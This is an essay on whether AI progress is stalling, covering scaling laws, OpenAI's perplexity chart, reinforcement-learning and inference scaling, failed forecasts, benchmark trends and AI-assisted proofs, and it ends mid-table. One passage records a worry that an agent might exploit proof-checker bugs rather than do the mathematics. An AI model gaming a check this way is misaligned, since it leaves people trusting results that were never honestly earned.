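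Ord's figure of a million and the figure of 49 above differ so much because they are the increases in compute needed to halve different things. The 2020 formula had no floor, so Ord's figure is for halving the whole loss. That is impossible under the later formula, because Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 is already close to the floor of 1.82. Using 49 times as much compute halves only the gap between the two. Under both formulas, equal improvements require multiplying the inputs.

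Optimists can accept all of this, because the inputs have been multiplying. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5 times a year, a 49-fold increase takes about two and a half years. Ord's objection becomes more pressing the longer that growth has to continue, since no industry can raise its spending several-fold every year for long. But the objection is about cost, and a scaling law can make every gain expensive without implying that gains run out.

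### Why the irreducible loss is no ceiling

The term E describes the text more than the model, although it looks like the limit that sceptics are searching for. Suppose a story contains the sentence "She rolled the die and got a four." Nobody can predict the last word with better than a one-in-six chance, so the loss on it is at least ln 6, or 1.79. The corrected estimate of E is almost the same, so even a perfect predictor would on average be about as unsure of the next token as of a roll of a die. A model that reached E would predict the next token as well as the preceding text allows.

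Predicting a text could require far more skill than writing it did, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). For instance, a writer might multiply two large prime numbers and publish the product followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes has to factorise the product, which is so much harder that banks have relied on the difficulty to keep messages secret.

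Average loss also hides improvements in important skills. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step of a hard argument, and a better model raises its probability from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by only ln(90) ÷ 1,000, or 0.0045, which is about 3 per cent of the reducible loss that Chinchilla had left.

No one knows where the floor is, either. The two estimates of E differ by 0.13, which is four fifths of Chinchilla's reducible loss. The floor also depends on the kind of text. OpenAI's recent models have a loss below 0.8 on computer code, less than half the "irreducible" figure for DeepMind's mixture of web pages and books, because code is much more predictable than prose.

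Scaling laws do not guarantee that scaling will produce any particular skill. Training on text teaches a model only what helps it predict that text, and a model that predicts human writing well also predicts human mistakes. The formula includes a limit on how well a model can predict text, but it does not establish whether capability has a limit.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

For years the leading companies kept their models' losses secret, so outsiders could only guess whether pretraining still worked. In November 2026, OpenAI published Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gave the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

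The measure is called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each word, drops the minus signs and averages the results. If a model gave "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1, the results would be 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.53. Perplexity is e raised to that average. Here it is 4.6, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between four or five equally likely words.

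| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These steps look small compared with the abilities that came with them. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could usefully reason in writing. At about 0.76, Pachocki writes, a model began answering questions that he and his colleagues had long thought about, one after another in a single chat thread. He admits that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which value. He expects something transformative next, at 0.70, but doesn't know what it will be, which makes the forecast less useful than it sounds.

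Researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the fall in loss at about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one.

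Steady progress along one scaling curve can't produce a jump like that. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the formula predicts that loss will fall by less each year. Either OpenAI's compute began growing much faster, or the company found methods that get more from the same compute, which moved it to a better curve. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the work. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against compute instead of dates. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how much compute each improvement took.

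It was reasonable to say in 2024 that pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that reached 0.876. So a bigger model did predict better, but for most of that period OpenAI built its products on base models that predicted little better than GPT-4.

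Some of the flatness and some of the later fall may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the same line of code becomes three long tokens instead of four short ones, each token is harder to predict, so the average loss rises even though the model is no worse. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the chart may not correct for this, which could hide real progress in 2024. He also reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

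The choice of code as the test also matters, because training a model on more code will lower its loss on code even if it learns little else. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the overall ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the only outside comparison so far, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same test with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes a fault in one company's software less likely, but it can't show that the test measures anything beyond skill at predicting code.

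### Does lower loss mean more capability?

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the figure takes no account of reinforcement learning, and much of the progress since 2024 came from there. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

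| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet showed the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with almost identical losses. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

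There is no upper bound on the perplexity a capable model can have. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately silly example, an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity is infinite and, judged by loss alone, it would be the worst model ever built.

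Even when loss and ability improve together, they can improve at different rates. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. At 80 per cent accuracy per step, it completes the task 11 per cent of the time. This rises to 35 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy, and to 90 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy. The jump is real for a user who needs the whole task done, even if accuracy per step improves steadily. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that many apparently sudden abilities reflect steady improvement measured with this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

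Equal gaps in capability scores may not represent equal differences in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Kaplan's table shows that o3 did better than GPT-4o on the benchmarks, but it can't establish that o3's lead over GPT-4o was twice as large as GPT-4.5's, although the points suggest it. A curve that seems to bend upwards or flatten out may therefore partly reflect how the scale was built.

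Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than they appear to in their exchange. Pachocki accepts that reasoning at length raises capability without lowering perplexity, and he describes the later stages of training as ways to elicit capabilities the model gained in pretraining. On that view, o3 did better than GPT-4o because OpenAI had learned to elicit more from nearly the same base model. Whether such gains can continue without a better base model depends on how reinforcement learning scales.

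### Reinforcement learning levels off, but at a height that moves

Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They measured the share of unseen mathematical problems that a model solved as its reinforcement learning continued. An S-curve fitted the results well. In slightly simplified notation:

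R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and R_max is the level at which the curve flattens. C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. A hypothetical model with a starting score of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 60 per cent, a C_mid of 10,000 hours and s equal to 1 would score 40 per cent after 10,000 hours, 56 per cent after 100,000 and 59.6 per cent after a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points and the second adds about 3.

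These curves had to level off by 100 per cent, the maximum score, but they flattened well below it. One early version of the recipe had a fitted ceiling of 52 per cent, which rose to 61 per cent when the researchers used higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. Larger models and models allowed to write longer answers also had higher ceilings. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

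This is a plateau in the technical literature, and an accelerationist who claims that every curve keeps rising is wrong about it. But the plateau is specific to one model trained in one way on one set of problems. A team that hits it can start again from a better base model, which gives Pachocki a good reason to keep caring about pretraining. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

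Even where the curve is still rising, further gains require far more compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Companies could make such large increases at first because they had been using so little compute for reinforcement learning. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another 10,000-fold increase is not feasible.

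### Paying for every answer

Inference compute has its own scaling curves. The simplest way to use more of it is to let a model attempt a problem repeatedly. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give an 18 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred give 87 per cent. Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On a set of real software faults, one model fixed 16 per cent with one attempt per fault and 56 per cent with 250.

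The method works only if someone can easily tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run the tests on 250 patches overnight, but an editor with 250 versions of a speech has to read them all. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord noted that scores like these, plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, look like a straight line between about 20 and 80 per cent. In that range, each further percentage point multiplies the compute required by about the same factor. In the software example, 250 times the compute raised the score by 40 points, or about five points per doubling.

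The cost of repeated attempts recurs with every question, unlike the cost of training. A company that spends $100 million on pretraining can spread it over billions of answers, but if a model needs 250 attempts per question, the company pays for all of them each time. That rules out brute force for most everyday work. The cost matters much less for a problem that needs solving only once, such as an open conjecture or a security hole in widely used software, so inference scaling can produce major results long before it is affordable for routine use.

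Falling prices weaken the objection. Epoch AI reported in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions was falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs $1,000 this year would cost $25 next year. But the rate varied enormously between tasks, and no known law predicts it.

### Is scaling fading as a strategy?

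Sara Hooker, former head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues that scaling is becoming less effective. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she observes that small models keep outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before, which couldn't happen if size were decisive. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, for example, outperformed Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Scaling laws reliably predict loss and little else, she says, and training uses a great deal of compute to memorise rare facts. She thinks better data, better training methods and more computation when answering now bring larger gains for less money, so companies that only build bigger models will be disappointed.

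Llama was small but was trained on far more text than Falcon, about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion. This answers only part of her point, because Llama also used about a fifth of the compute. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. The rest of the improvement came from better training methods.

Newer evidence supports her on this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, which is close to the 49-fold increase in compute that halves the reducible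 loss. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, much less than outsiders had assumed. Some of the progress that people credited to scale must therefore have come from better methods.

But scale still helps when methods improve. Meta also trained Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, on much the same data, and it comfortably beat the smaller version. A company that learns to get 44 times as much from its compute can save money, or it can keep spending and train a model that would have needed 44 times as much compute with the old methods. Leading companies have mostly kept spending, and they also need a lot of compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Hooker has good grounds for saying that size alone is a poor strategy and a poor way to judge who is ahead, but her evidence doesn't show that adding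 compute to a good training method has stopped improving models.

It is still unclear how the two kinds of progress combine at the largest scale. Patel and Han's biggest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of Anthropic's 10²⁶. A technique that makes a small model 12 times as efficient may help a huge one much more, or not at all, and only the companies that can afford to test it at that scale know which.

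## Has every predicted wall been broken?

Optimists also argue, without relying on a formula, that AI systems have got past one limit after another that critics announced, so they will probably get past the next. Testing this argument means comparing what the critics wrote with what happened. Only claims that name a capability and a date can be tested this way, which rules out predictions such as "AI will disappoint" or "AI will amaze".

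### The walls of 2022 to 2025

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has warned of a wall for longer than almost anyone. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had expected this since 2012. In March 2022 he wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus, that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". Both claims are hedged with "may", so neither can be proved wrong.

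Marcus was more specific when he wrote that larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His claim about reasoning looked wrong within a year, when GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 70 per cent for GPT-3.5. His claim about truthfulness held up better, because GPT-4 and its successors still made up facts. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about "why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". That claim has no deadline, and companies now combine larger models with so much reinforcement learning and reasoning that nobody may ever test scaling on its own.

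His predictions for specific years have been more accurate. In March 2024 he predicted that 2024 would bring several models at GPT-4's level, no massive advance beyond it, and no robust solution to hallucinations, which are made-up claims that a model states as fact. The first and third predictions were right. The second was mostly right, though OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, that September.

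The sceptics have been most consistently right about reliability. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

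The next predicted wall came in November 2024, when The Information reported that GPT models were improving more slowly. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters reported in a headline that current methods had "hit limitations". Sam Altman answered on X, "there is no wall".

The report about Orion was accurate. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5, and it was a modest improvement. The broader headline was true of pretraining as companies then practised it, but not of AI progress as a whole. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent. Altman's four words can't be judged right or wrong, because he specified neither a capability nor a date.

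That same December, Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because "we have but one internet". Nobody can score this prediction either, because he gave no date and almost any change in method would end pretraining "as we know it". Anyone who took him to mean that pretraining could bring no further improvement was wrong, given how fast OpenAI's loss fell in 2026. But he also suggested that agents, synthetic data and more compute at the time of answering might come next, and developers did turn to all three.

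### A collapse in the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs take 7 moves and 10 discs take 1,023. The models did well on short stacks but showed a "complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities", and telling them the method did not improve their results.

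A small error rate alone can produce a collapse like this. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish 8 discs in 77 per cent of attempts, 10 discs in 36 per cent and 12 discs in under 2 per cent. Such errors can't be the whole explanation, because the Apple team also found that models wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, even though they should have needed more.

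Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as a co-author and which he later said had begun as a joke. It made at least one good point, that Apple had given the models zero on some puzzles about ferrying rival groups across a river that had no solution. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed, but they still ran into trouble at about eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi.

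In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant used a language model to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Their program asked the model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. Apple's finding therefore held for the models it tested when they worked on their own, but it did not limit what people could build with them.

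### Why GPT-5 disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Marcus's opinion and Newport's question can't be scored as right or wrong, but many readers took them as signs of a stall, which didn't happen.

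The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale, helps explain the disappointment with GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 150, about 24 points above GPT-4 but less than 8 above o1, whose full version had come out eight months earlier. People who had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had already seen most of it in earlier releases. Epoch also estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so its reception was a poor test of whether scaling still worked.

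### Optimists' missed dates

Optimists have often been just as wrong, usually about timing. The table lists forecasts by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who were among the founders of AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, alongside later ones by Elon Musk and Dario Amodei.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due by | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1968 | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, a minor open problem in algebra, in 1996 | Failed |
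| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better" than radiologists | 2021 | Programs matched specialists on some narrow tasks | Failed |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service, with safety monitors, in 2025 | Failed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Nobody agrees on a test | Too vague |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Anthropic reported over 80 per cent of its own code in May 2026 | Failed on the date |

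Marcus opened his 2022 essay with Hinton's forecast, noting that no radiologist had lost a job to AI. Hinton had predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists, which isn't quite the same as replacing them, since they also talk to patients and decide which scans to order. But he did say that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and any hospital that had listened would now be short of them.

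These examples were chosen because they are famous, so counting the failures on each side would prove little. A better test is to ask many forecasters the same question in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records in other fields put the probability at 2.3 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. Both groups were far too cautious on this question, as systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

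### The scores since then

| Measure | Early score | Later high score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | Single figures, March 2025 | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
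| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8, GPT-4, March 2023 | 167, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 50% success | 3.5 minutes, GPT-4, March 2023 | At least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the model in two harnesses on the same day. A harness is the software that passes a model the state of the game and manages its memory. The lower score, 62.7 per cent, comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, so it is the only one that can be fairly compared with the 0.5 per cent at launch. The higher score comes from a harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. The difference shows that a model's apparent limit can lie in the software around it.

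Between the two scores, in June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors that affected 42 per cent of its problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent is therefore not an exact measurement, although the corrections could not plausibly account for most of it. GPT-6 Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that had defeated every model, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

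Faulty marking can also make AI progress appear to hit a wall. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair, choosing problems that models often failed. At least 59 per cent of those audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so even a programmer who fixed every fault properly could have stalled at around 84 per cent because of the tests.

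METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to test stronger models. In March 2026 it found a modelling problem, and fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards but every 196 days over the full period from 2019. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach about 275 hours after a year at the first rate and 58 hours at the second.

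On the Epoch index, the best score rose 17 points in the thirteen months after GPT-5, slightly faster than the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch had measured before. The index has no natural unit, so this rise rules out a stall on its benchmarks but doesn't measure how much more useful the models became. Scores were still rising in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were level on the Epoch index and scored 65 and 62 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the leaders had scored 53 in early September.

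### What choosing the tests does to the record

Researchers design benchmarks to be hard for current models and abandon them once models get nearly everything right, so scores on almost every well-known benchmark start low and end high. Charts of skills that improve slowly are less interesting, and skills that nobody can score automatically may not be charted.

When testers choose questions because a model failed them, its score can rise later even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems. Testers run it once and keep the 50 or so problems it got wrong, so its score on the new test is zero. When they run the same model again, it solves about 25 of those problems, and its score rises to about 50 per cent. This effect can't explain much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because the score of 0.5 per cent came from running models on the finished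 test. But it is a good reason to ignore the first point on some charts.

Selection weakens the record more as evidence about AI in general than as evidence about the skills tested. ARC-AGI-3's designers chose its games to make a test that would last, not because models were about to learn them. The best standard score still rose from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent in less than six months.

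### What has anyone verified in mathematics?

Open problems avoid some of these objections because no answer exists to leak. However, it is difficult to establish that a proposed answer is right. Lean can check the steps of a proof, but people still have to confirm that the statement being proved is the problem they wanted solved.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, one of which is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Clay accepts either a proof that this never happens or a proof that it can, and the second kind may include a smooth outside force pushing the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove that it can happen with such a force. About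 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours.

The agents finished work that people had mostly done. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who stacked infinitely many smooth flows on top of one another. In a post about a closely related result, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains how such a stack can blow up. Each broad, slow pattern in the fluid amplifies a smaller, faster one, which takes over just in time to amplify the next. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could already make a fluid blow up this way, but only with a force too rough for Clay's rules. The missing step was to make the force smooth.

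OpenAI ran the Lean check itself, using GPT-6 Astra, and published the code so that others could repeat it. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it. The problem had been a real barrier, but Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved.

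On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed something stronger, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the proof relies on a numerical certificate the team had not yet released.

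Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on the same day, and the evidence for it is much firmer. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Number theorists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Volunteers put that version in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof.

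A fault in Lean itself was a reasonable worry. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof-checkers that year, and that people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He never saw an agent try this unprompted, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

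unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified a generalised version of the hypothesis. It covers one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and leaves wider versions open. Clay's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider a prize.

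It is harder to verify how much of the achievement belongs to AI. Alpöge guided the work, but he credits Claude with key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which mathematicians are still reading. If it is correct, Masullo proved the same result, though more slowly. Tao said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Until people understand Alpöge's proof better, nobody can say whether Claude helped to supply either or whether Tao's expectation was wrong.

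The successes should also be compared with the number of attempts. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems. If each group answers roughly one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9 per cent of them. That rate is astonishing for research problems, but it also means roughly ten failures or unremarkable results for each success. Some of the successes may not hold up, since CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* mentions shortcomings in some of the Lean proofs that OpenAI had published.

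Experts are still predicting walls. OpenAI also announced a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after confirming that the Lean code matched the problem, though they said they didn't fully understand the argument. The second half, the mass gap, remains open. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". He helped to write the official problem, so his guess deserves respect, but he gave no date, so nobody will be able to judge whether he was right.

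### Exponentials, S-curves and stacks of S-curves

Sceptics respond to any rising chart by saying that every exponential in nature eventually flattens. Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, gives his own height as an example.

He is right that exponential growth ends, but early data can't show when. The table follows three imaginary skills that all start at 1 and at first double every year. One has no ceiling, and the others follow S-curves that level off at 100,000 and 1,000.

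| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3,935 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 14,078 | 943 |

After six years the lowest curve is only 6 per cent below the exponential, and real measurements have much larger errors than that. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With errors of that size, a single reading in year 10 could not reliably distinguish the first column from the last, even though the third skill would already be halfway to its ceiling. The data at that point would not justify either declaring a wall or denying one. By year 12 the difference between the columns would be obvious.

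Optimists answer that technology moves from one S-curve to the next. When chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds in the mid-2000s, they put several processors on each chip. When gains from pretraining slowed in 2024, AI companies turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Romero accepts that a stack of S-curves can look like an exponential for a long time, but he replies that the stack must level off unless the supply of new curves is inexhaustible. He also concedes that this could take longer than humanity has left, in which case his point doesn't help forecast the next ten years.

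Progress can slow well before researchers run out of new methods. Suppose each method improves performance tenfold and then stops helping. If a new one arrives every two years, performance rises a thousandfold in six years. If the first takes two years to exhaust, the second four and the third eight, the same gain takes fourteen years. In that case, annual growth falls from over 200 per cent during the first method to about 33 per cent during the third, even though every method worked and no wall appeared. Continued growth therefore depends on how quickly researchers find the next method, which a chart of past scores doesn't show.

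### How much can a run of broken walls prove?

The optimists' argument is an induction, and a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough measure of its strength. If something has happened n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Even if five predicted walls out of five had fallen, the chance that the sixth would fall would be 6 ÷ 7, or 86 per cent. The chance that the next ten would all fall would be only 6 ÷ 16, or 38 per cent. The rule is crude, since walls differ and some of the sceptics' claims held. A good record is a much stronger reason to bet against the next announced limit than to believe that no limit will ever hold, though optimists tend to treat the two conclusions as one.

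Researchers have also got around some limits without removing them. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections can't learn certain simple patterns, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. The proof still holds, but the limit stopped mattering once researchers learned to train networks with more layers. A sceptic can therefore correctly identify a method's limits and still be wrong about the field's, as happened again with pretraining in 2024.

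Aviation shows that progress can stall even after a predicted wall is broken. Some engineers thought that no aircraft could fly faster than sound until Chuck Yeager did it in 1947, and from 1976 Concorde carried passengers at twice that speed. But Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and today's airliners cruise at about the speed of a Boeing 707 in 1958, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted even faster ones. Supersonic flight burned too much fuel and made too much noise for enough people to pay for it.

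## Will data, power, chips or money run out first?

AI development could slow as air travel did, without meeting a scientific barrier, if its inputs became too scarce or expensive. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined whether companies could keep making training runs (each the full training of one model) about four times larger every year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. The table gives the largest run that each input would allow, with chip supply measured in Nvidia H100s.

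| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
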